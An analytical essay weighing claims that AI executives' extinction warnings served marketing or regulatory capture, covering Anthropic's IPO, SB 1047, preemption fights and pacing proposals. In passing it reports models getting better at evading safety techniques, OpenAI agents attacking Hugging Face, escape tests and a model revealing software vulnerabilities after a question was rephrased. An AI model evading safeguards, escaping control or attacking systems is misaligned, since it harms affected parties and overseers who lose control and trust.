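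In the strong version of the argument, all three steps lead to the conclusion that marketing was the motive. The weak version leaves out the last step, and its conclusion is only that the warnings worked as marketing, whatever the speakers intended. Similarly, a locksmith who tells his neighbours about a burglary may sell more locks even if he only wanted them to be careful.

People who make the argument often switch between the two versions without saying so. Calo's line in Undark, "Doomsaying is great marketing", describes the effect of warnings, but he offered it as a reason AI researchers might want to give them.

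### From GPT-2 to the extinction statement

In February 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. The announcement did not mention extinction. The company first released a model 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review, then larger ones over the next nine months.

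Parts of OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement read like an advertisement. The company described the model's writing as "of unprecedented quality" and ended by telling anyone excited about cutting-edge language models that it was hiring. But the company also admitted that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that users needed a few tries to get a good sample.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model that November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but nobody seemed to have done much harm with it. The fear may have been exaggerated, or holding back the full model may have helped prevent misuse.

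Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI also withheld the large versions of Grover, a similar model they had built, according to a timeline from OpenAI. A university had much less to gain than OpenAI from making a language model sound frightening, so their decision suggests that researchers could honestly have believed the risk justified a delay.

Seven years later, Altman accused Anthropic of using the same tactic when it limited its Claude Mythos model to selected organisations in April 2026 and warned about the model's hacking abilities. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Altman called this "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to threatening people with a bomb, then offering them a shelter for $100 million. He had a commercial reason to belittle Anthropic, and his own company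 had once withheld a model. His remark is evidence that AI executives know fear can sell, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic's fear was insincere.

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, had already named a related problem, *criti-hype*, which is criticism that repeats a product's own claims. For example, an advertising firm might boast that its software can make anyone buy anything, and a critic might warn that the software is destroying free will. The critic has accepted the boast, so if the software barely works, the critic has misled the public and given the firm free publicity.

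In Vinsel's account, critics spread the hype, though they may have nothing to sell and may dislike the company. Criti-hype therefore fits the weak version of the marketing argument better than the strong one. Vice applied the idea to claims that AI will kill everyone, and added that people say such things "when they're selling something".

In March 2023, the *Los Angeles Times* columnist Brian Merchant argued that for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI "serves your marketing strategy", as quoted in the newspaper's *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) reports that Merchant thought OpenAI was counting on contracts with large companies, which it could win by persuading them that they needed AI to survive a coming upheaval.

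That explanation is plausible, but it concerns a different fear. Buying ChatGPT can relieve a company's worry about falling behind its competitors, but it doesn't relieve anyone's worry about extinction.

The Statement on AI Risk drew more accusations that May. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people who shout "hold me back!" before a fight, and called their warning a form of bluffing. But Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* also quotes him as saying, "They mean well. Most of them." If he is right, most of the signatories were not bluffing, and only the weak version of the argument applies to them.

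### The revival before Anthropic's share offering

In 2026 the critics could point to a more specific motive, because Anthropic was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of the paperwork. Reuters' *Anthropic delays IPO launch* (2026) reported in early September that the company would not start marketing the shares until mid-October at the earliest.

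Coxon's resignation post followed on 8 September. Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and on 12 September he published an essay calling for AI's capabilities to improve more slowly. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei.

Four days later, the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of escaping AI agents and predictions of disaster generate press coverage and impress potential investors. The full title makes the stronger claim that AI companies encourage these fears in order to make money. Marx thought the companies themselves were the greater threat, because of the damage they do to the environment.

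Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, made a more careful case in October. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) quoted Coxon insisting that "This is not a marketing stunt" and replied that a warning could be both alarmist and advertising. He thought the most valuable companies in history needed to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. His was the weak version of the argument, in which warnings from Coxon and Amodei were part of the sales pitch "intentional or not".

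The dates support the strong version less than they seem to. Anthropic submitted its draft in June and set its listing for 19 November, according to Barmann (2026) in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*. Its leaders had been warning about AI for years, so they would probably have given some warnings during those five and a half months anyway. Coxon had also left the company and was accusing it of gambling with people's lives, which would be an odd message for Anthropic to arrange just before selling its shares. The website The State of AI concluded that the theory of a stunt before the listing had problems in its details, though it said that "doom talk" had been good for Anthropic.

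On 26 October, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a share offering to investors. In it, the company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Descriptions of risks took up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

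The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing doesn't by itself show that the company was advertising its own dangers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the section ran to 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta's, but the filing of Quantinuum, another technology company, had 50,400. Many of Anthropic's pages covered ordinary financial problems, such as agreements that require it to pay for computing power even if customers stop using it. Listed companies also have a legal reason to disclose risks, and leaving out extinction would have been awkward for Anthropic after Hubinger's public estimate.

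One part of the prospectus did make danger a reason to invest. In a letter to prospective shareholders, Anthropic's founders wrote that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". Ortutay noted that Anthropic presented the share offering as a step towards reducing the risks. The offering therefore sounds more worthwhile when the risks seem greater.

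Other passages would be strange in a sales document. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, that human reviewers might not be able to keep up with the models, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

### Danger and power

Serazio summed up the first step of the argument in a joke: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". The inference is weaker than it sounds, because something can be dangerous without being competent. Asbestos is dangerous without being intelligent, and a car with bad brakes is dangerous because it doesn't work properly. GPT-2 could have flooded the internet with convincing spam, but people wouldn't have trusted it to answer their email when it wrote about fires burning under water.

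Warnings about loss of control imply that a system is very capable, but also that it may not do what its owner wants. An office manager choosing software wants it to be both capable and obedient, and such a warning makes it more appealing in only one of those ways. Besides, most warnings about extinction concern future systems. Hubinger called the risk from existing models low, so his estimate gives customers little reason to think more highly of the models now on sale.

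The inference works better for investors, because they are paying for what a company might build later. An investor who cares only about money can also ignore the risk of extinction when choosing between shares in an AI company and shares in a supermarket chain, because both would be worthless if AI killed everyone. To that investor, the warnings suggest only that AI will be enormously powerful if things go well.

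A disaster short of extinction could hurt an AI company's investors more than other investors. If an AI system shuts down a country's hospitals, a supermarket's shareholders will probably be fine, while the AI company's may lose everything to lawsuits. A cynical executive trying to impress investors should therefore talk about extinction and keep quiet about smaller disasters. Anthropic's leaders talked about extinction and about smaller disasters, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

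### Investors, customers and staff

The best evidence that warnings are good for business is Anthropic's success. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* pointed out that Anthropic, known for urging caution, had just passed OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up, at nearly $1 trillion. It also overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to spending data from the finance company Ramp, reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

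This shows that a company can warn loudly and still thrive, but not that the warnings helped. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. The warnings of September 2026 can't explain either milestone, or Reuters' description of the planned offering as a $2 trillion flotation, because all three came earlier.

Companies whose leaders played down the danger also did very well. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter, calculated that Nvidia's market value rose by 701% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion. During that time, its chief executive compared AI to a microwave. Investors evidently didn't need warnings of extinction to believe that AI was powerful. By December 2024, Lovely thought AI companies no longer needed doomsday fears to attract investors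 or engineers, if they ever had.

A reputation for safety may be worth more to a company than a reputation for danger. In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) writes that Anthropic's emphasis on safety assured corporate buyers that its models were less risky than competitors'. She argues that engineers and investors took the company's talk of catastrophic risk as a sign of diligence. In this account, customers buy because they trust the company to be careful with something dangerous, and they don't have to infer that its models are powerful because they are dangerous.

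Altman's joke about the bomb shelter is a hostile description of the same thing. People will pay for the safer choice only if they believe the alternatives are dangerous, so a company with a reputation for safety gains when people worry about AI in general. Gioino offers no sales figures, though, and nobody seems to have tested whether business customers who hear such warnings spend more.

Warnings may also help a company recruit, but the worried researchers they attract may resign and denounce it, as Coxon did.

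### What the warnings cost

Airlines learned to avoid talk of danger in their marketing, which suggests that it doesn't reliably sell products. Gioino cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against advertisements that showed mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because any of these might make people think of a crash. In the 1980s, Pan Am advertised its security during a wave of threats. A bomb then destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, and according to an aviation security expert, that convinced airlines to stop using the word "safe" in their marketing.

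Most AI advertising also avoids mentioning danger. Serazio studied more than 70 commercials for AI products and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment, with software helping people run book clubs or write their children's fan letters. This finding is hard to reconcile with his argument, since companies apparently choose a much more cheerful message when they pay to reach customers.

Anthropic tried a darker approach in its television commercial "There's hope in hard questions", which opened with a burning house and included rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Altman said he had thought it was satire. Gioino suspects general audiences came away thinking every AI company, including Anthropic, was bringing about a grim future.

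*How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* reports that several of Anthropic's own investors complained in private chats that Amodei's promotion of regulation was hurting the company and the wider technology industry. Before investing, one had noted as an unusual risk that he didn't think Amodei cared about making money, but he invested anyway.

Public hostility was also a business problem by autumn 2026. Gizmodo, citing a CNBC report, wrote that Anthropic would tell investors that public antipathy to AI and data centres was a key risk. Amodei has denied that executives' warnings caused this hostility, and blames the industry for not yet delivering benefits such as cures for diseases. He has an interest in that explanation, but the experiments suggest that warnings had only a modest effect.

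Hostility can also affect executives personally. After a firebombing near his home in April 2026, Altman wrote, "The fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. There is no good evidence that executives' warnings provoked the attack.

Anthropic's warnings did not cause its worst disputes with the government. It lost federal business in February 2026 after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In June, the government ordered it to withdraw its most advanced models after Amazon researchers reportedly found that they could get one of them to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Fortune (2026) quoted one commentator, Linthicum, who thought Anthropic was hurting itself most, including its future share price, by fighting the government. Still, a company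 that has called its models dangerous will find it harder to object when officials treat them as dangerous.

Barmann described November, the month Anthropic chose for its listing, as about the worst time for the AI industry in recent memory. If the September warnings were meant to prepare investors for the listing, the effort went badly.

### The motive

Even if the warnings had made AI companies a lot of money, that wouldn't show why leaders gave them. Altman and Musk both warned about superintelligence before OpenAI existed. Lovely also cites a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting and asked him to tone down his talk about AI's dangers, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. At least one major technology executive therefore saw fear of AI as bad for business.

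Lovely asked an employee at one of the leading AI companies whether the industry's major founders took the danger of extinction seriously. The employee said they had discussed it in private with "basically everyone relevant" and thought it was usually "quite a genuine concern". The employee was anonymous and had a stake in the industry, but the emails between OpenAI's founders suggest the same.

Altman is the most plausible case for the strong version of this argument. A reader of Lovely's article argued that Altman's behaviour fits someone who exaggerated the risk of extinction to win support for OpenAI, then played it down once safety became less profitable. Lovely largely accepted that this was possible and thought OpenAI had gained more from such hype than any other company, but he still guessed that Altman believed what he wrote in 2015. Altman's behaviour could also have a simpler explanation,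 that he was sincerely worried and later found the worry inconvenient.

The strong version, that the warnings were mostly meant to sell products, therefore fails as a general explanation. Some people warned about AI before they had products, often to their own disadvantage, while many executives with more to sell gave no such warnings. The strong version could still be right about particular statements. When a company describes its new model as too dangerous for most people and then offers it to selected customers, someone at the company has probably noticed the description's marketing value.

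The weak version of the argument is defensible in a narrower form than Serazio gave it. Warnings probably help some AI companies appeal to investors, engineers and corporate buyers, especially when the company can also claim to be more careful than its competitors. They seem at least as likely to hurt a company's standing with the general public as to help it. Nobody has measured the overall effect on any company's sales or value.

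### Motive and truth

Many people with no AI product to sell have given the same warning, including Bengio and former AI company employees such as Kokotajlo. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish, and advised Amodei against making AI systems ever larger. They also quote Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, in 2023. She put the chance that AI would kill everyone at about 15%.

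These people can have interests of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to promote, and Calo suggested that computer science laboratories willing to talk about extinction might attract donations. But their interests differ from an AI company's, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the race to superintelligence, which would ruin the companies' plans. Their independence counts against the strong version of the marketing argument but not the weak one, because, as Vinsel argued, sincere critics can advertise a product too.

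Yudkowsky and Soares mainly reply that none of this can show whether AI is dangerous. "If discussing danger is profitable, that doesn't affect whether the danger is real," they write, and the same holds if it is unprofitable. They say that to find out, people have to ask how very intelligent machines would behave and whether anyone could make them friendly. Samrat X and Sharma start out more suspicious but reach a similar conclusion, that AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may also kill everyone.

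This reply refutes the argument that extinction is a fantasy because Altman profits from talking about it. Motives still matter, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the executives' motives are weak evidence of how much to trust them. Someone who can follow the technical arguments can mostly ignore who is making them. Most people can't check those arguments and have to decide whom to believe, so they have good reason to give more weight to Bengio's warning than to the same words from an executive with a financial stake in AI.

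## The argument that the warnings were meant to win favourable regulation

In 2023, some of the executives who warned about extinction asked lawmakers to regulate their companies. Critics suspected they were using fear to get rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. This suspicion is easier to check than most theories about what executives secretly think, because companies have to take a position when lawmakers draft a bill.

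### How a rule can protect the companies it binds

*Regulatory capture* is the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation, and that governments design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry might want subsidies, fixed prices, or control over who can enter its market. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines' routes and fares. It had not let any new major airline start up since its creation in 1938.

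A licence can keep competitors out even if the government never refuses anyone. Suppose an AI licence costs $20 million a year in tests, audits and legal fees, whatever the size of the company. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on the licence. One with $40 million in revenue would spend half of it, and would probably close or give up building its own models.

The large company has still spent $20 million, so it gains only if it wins enough of its competitors' customers. If ten of these small companies closed, they would leave behind $400 million of business. Suppose the large company won a quarter of that and kept 30% of the new revenue as profit. It would earn an extra $30 million and end up $10 million ahead. If it won only a tenth, it would earn an extra $12 million and end up $8 million worse off.

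An exemption for small companies would change this result. If only developers with more than $500 million in revenue needed the licence, all ten small companies would stay in business, and the large one would pay $20 million without eliminating any of them. The exemption might not help a start-up that hopes to challenge the leaders, since it would eventually have to cross the threshold. It also might not help developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. If the law requires developers to be able to shut their models down, a company that has given away thousands of copies may be unable to comply, however much it spends.

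Weak regulation can benefit an industry too. Congress can pass a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called *preemption*. A company that faces strict laws in California and New York might welcome a weak national law in their place.

### The charge and the people who make it

Applied to AI, the argument has three steps.

1. Leaders who warned about AI also asked governments for rules.
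2. The rules would burden their rivals more than their own companies.
3. That was why they asked.

As with the marketing argument, the last step doesn't follow from the others, because a leader can profit from a rule and still sincerely want it.

The investor Marc Andreessen made the charge in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay from June 2023. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's story about bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported the same laws because they profited from selling it illegally. Andreessen accepted that some people who feared AI were sincere, but he cast the chief executives who wanted regulation as bootleggers seeking protection from start-ups and open-source developers. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups.

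That October, LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. Meta let people download its Llama models, so limits on releasing powerful models would have hurt it more than OpenAI or Anthropic. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, critics on the left popularised the idea that executives were exaggerating the danger for their own benefit, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance later put forward versions of it.

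David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He opposed state regulation of AI, and start-up investors generally gain from fewer rules.

Having an interest in the outcome doesn't make the accusers' charge or Altman's warnings false. A better test is how companies with different aims would respond to different rules.

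| What the company mainly wants | A strict rule for the largest developers only | An expensive licence that everyone needs | A mild national law that cancels stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| To reduce the danger | Support | Support, if it makes AI safer | Oppose |
| To hold back smaller rivals | Oppose | Support | Little interest |
| To avoid burdens on itself | Oppose | Oppose | Support |

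Real companies want several of these things at once, and a company worried about AI may still oppose a rule it thinks is badly written. But a company that supports a strict rule for large developers is probably not just trying to hold back small ones.

### A licence in Washington and a complaint in Brussels

Altman made the best-known request for regulation when he testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He proposed a new agency that would license any AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. He also called for safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and for audits by independent experts.

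This sounds like Stigler's account of an industry that wants control over who can enter its market. But Altman also told the senators that the pressure should fall mostly on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that new rules should not slow smaller companies and open-source researchers. In *Governance of superintelligence*, published six days later, OpenAI wrote that projects below a significant capability threshold should not need licences or audits. This exemption would have spared nearly every start-up that existed then, but it would have done less for a new company trying to catch up with OpenAI.

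OpenAI had been less keen on regulation in Europe. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in June 2023 that the company had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act, which puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, though it could be used for high-risk purposes. On this view, some responsibility would shift from the company that made a model to the businesses that used it.

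Eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European law but would stop operating there if it couldn't. He took this back within days. Altman had asked the Senate for a new law while his company was trying to weaken one that European lawmakers were already writing. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can want licences for dangerous future models and lighter rules for GPT-3.

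### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's 2024 California bill, SB 1047, was a more demanding test of this argument. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, which left out almost every start-up. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose failures led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

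The Obsolete Newsletter reports that Google, OpenAI and Meta strongly opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, including dropping a proposed new state agency. After Wiener made many of these changes, Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain. Musk supported the bill even though it could have covered his own AI company. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also urged Newsom to sign it.

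Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The bill protected small companies by covering only the largest and most expensive models, and one of his reasons for the veto was that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

OpenAI fought SB 1047, the first serious attempt in the United States to pass binding safety rules, which would be odd if its warnings were a campaign for regulation. A defender of the capture argument could reply that the bill was the wrong sort of regulation, because it bound the largest companies and spared their small rivals. But a company that wanted to burden small rivals could have asked California to lower the bill's threshold, whereas Kwon asked the state to leave the matter to the federal government.

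OpenAI's opposition also makes its warnings look less sincere. Altman had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, and someone who believes that should be willing to accept a fairly clumsy law. Kwon's preference for federal rules is a possible excuse, and it matches what Altman had asked the Senate for. But if that was the real reason, OpenAI should have welcomed strict federal rules.

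### From licences to preemption

In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency that could withhold AI licences. But in March 2025, OpenAI proposed that companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. That May, Senator Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be to require government approval in advance, as Cruz thought Europe did. Altman said it would be "disastrous".

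This fits poorly with both the sincere reading and the capture reading. A company that feared AI, or wanted to hold back small rivals, would have had some reason to welcome approval in advance, while one that wanted to avoid burdens on itself would not. Altman could also have decided that the danger was smaller than he had thought, or that losing to China was a greater danger.

Amodei, by contrast, opposed a proposal in Congress that summer to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he thought ten years was far too long given how fast AI was improving, and that he wanted a national transparency standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

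California then passed SB 53, a milder law that requires transparency and protects whistleblowers, according to Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026). Its strictest requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed certain federal or European agreements.

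The law Anthropic supported would require little new work from it. Amodei had pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies without any legal obligation. Requiring such policies by law makes other companies catch up, so it does burden some rivals more. But because of the revenue threshold, the rivals with the most to do would be other large companies, not the start-ups that Andreessen and Sacks said they were worried about.

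The disagreement moved into elections in August 2025, when a group of political committees called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it favoured one light set of national rules over many state laws. An early target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, his state's frontier AI safety law. Meta funded committees of its own. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side (unrelated to the polling firm Public First).

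Brockman gave the money personally, so it doesn't prove what OpenAI wanted. Still, most of this spending went towards preventing state regulation. If the industry as a whole had been frightening people in order to be regulated, it probably wouldn't have spent so much to prevent it.

### Two proposals in June 2026

OpenAI published its own plan for federal regulation in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan described preemption of state laws in far more detail than how to measure dangers, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models. Lawmakers would have to work out much of the rest. A company might well write such a plan mainly to escape state laws, but it might also do so because it hadn't finished working out the details.

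Anthropic published a rival plan eight days later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that transparency laws such as SB 53 were no longer enough. He wanted mandatory testing by a qualified third party for every model above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. Under the plan, the government could block a model that failed, and safeguards would guard against political favouritism in its decisions.

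Amodei also said he hadn't asked for this earlier because he thought nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so a strict law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. This explains Anthropic's lukewarm support for SB 1047, though a company that wanted to delay regulation would say the same thing.

Amodei compared his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which checks that aircraft are safe. Stigler's example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, also regulated aviation, but it decided which airlines could fly where and what they could charge. Congress later abolished it. Amodei's proposal is closer to the FAA because any developer whose model is safe enough could pass. It would become more like the board if officials could reject models for vague reasons, or if the tests became so expensive that only established companies could afford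 them.

By then Congress had a bipartisan bill to preempt state AI laws. According to LawAI, a think tank, the Republican Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support it before Lori Trahan agreed. She wrote that Anthropic's announcement about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model had helped persuade her. So a company's warning about its own product did help to produce the bill.

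That doesn't mean Anthropic planned it, or that the bill would mainly help large companies, though some critics thought the bill would. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". She meant that states could no longer add stronger protections to a national minimum.

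### The calls to slow down

Amodei went further on 12 September 2026, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during the summer.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this even if no other company did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. The plan did not involve stopping development, and Amodei thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time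 were too weak to teach researchers much.

The agreement between companies deserves the most suspicion. Competitors who agree to hold back what they produce may be forming a cartel, which American antitrust law generally forbids. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted a US antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leading company could benefit from this, because it would keep its position while everyone spent less on racing. But outside evaluators would make it harder to use safety as a cover for a cartel, and competitors who stayed out of the agreement could catch up.

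Altman made the same promise about evaluators the same day. He also wrote that AI development "should be slower than it otherwise could be" and, according to ABC7 New York, that companies should start coordinating without waiting for legislation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he expected this to have downsides but thought it worthwhile. According to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

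A voluntary slowdown doesn't bind small competitors, so it is a poor way to hold them back. It could, however, discourage lawmakers from acting, since they may see less need for a law if companies seem to be behaving well. OpenAI did at least go beyond a promise when it paused training later that month.

### Trump, Sacks and Beijing respond

President Trump answered with six social media posts on 14 September. He called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. According to Stan (2026), in *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears*, he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

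This assumes the opposite of the capture argument, though people sometimes treat the two as the same. According to the capture argument, leaders want regulation because their companies would profit from it. If regulation would bankrupt those companies, a simple explanation for the leaders' request is that they believe their own warnings. Trump instead blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He also accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026).

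Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act. Trump had political reasons to dismiss the warnings. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, argues that Trump had come to see the AI boom, with its new data centres, rising share prices and lead over China, as his own achievement. Opposition to data centres had also become a major issue in the November elections.

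Sacks's version was closer to an accusation of regulatory capture. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected to the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. Companies that charge for access to their models have a reason to fear free ones, which would explain why they might want rules on open models. But it doesn't explain Coxon's attack on Anthropic, which started the wave.

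China's foreign ministry complained too. Asked about Amodei's essay, a spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt efforts to govern AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Amodei had called for the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Beijing had an obvious interest in getting those restrictions lifted, and Chinese companies were selling powerful models that often cost less than American ones.

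Beijing's criticism had some merit, because chip controls fit the second step of the capture argument better than any other rule Amodei supported. They hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors and leave Anthropic free to buy the same chips. But they also fit his stated fear of dictators with powerful AI, so his support for them isn't enough to tell which motive mattered more. Beijing did not deny that AI was dangerous. A day before the spokesman's comments, China's minister of state security had warned that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order, and had named an Anthropic model among those with advanced hacking abilities.

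### Anthropic's leaked bill

The most damaging evidence against Anthropic came out in October, when Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had quietly shown to lawmakers. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

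Those numbers weren't unusual. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on Obernolte and Trahan's bill, by then called the FRONTIER Act, describes almost the same threshold for that bill's emergency powers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the serious weaknesses elsewhere:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, and AI companies could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".
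- To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'.
- The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the company, its users and the public. The draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
- The bill would override state laws such as SB 53 and stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

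Hashim thought the bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was, though he praised its provisions on company security and automated AI research. In June, Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe models. The October draft would have given it that power, but the government might rarely have been able to use it.

This is capture by weak rules rather than by rules that crush small competitors. But Anthropic also had a more specific reason to be wary of officials, because the Trump administration had forced it to withdraw its most advanced models in June. A company with that experience might want a judge to check any order to block a model. Hashim, too, thought the bill looked like a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government, which is still a different aim from protecting the public.

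Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's June ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company would ultimately like. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) was unpersuaded, arguing that companies circulate a draft to show what they are asking for. Cimino also said the preemption wording was "not precise enough", and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would revise it.

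### The companies' records differ

The capture argument hardly applies to Meta. Its leaders didn't sign the 2023 extinction statement, and it fought SB 1047 and funded political committees, which fits a company that doesn't want regulation and doesn't claim to. Google's record is less consistent, because Hassabis signed the statement and Google then opposed the bill. He runs a laboratory inside a much larger company, so he may not control its lobbying.

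OpenAI asked for the rule that most resembled a barrier to entry, then spent much of the next three years resisting binding rules. It seems to have been trying more to avoid burdens than to impose them on small rivals. This casts doubt on the capture argument in its usual form, and also on how much OpenAI's earlier warnings guided its actions.

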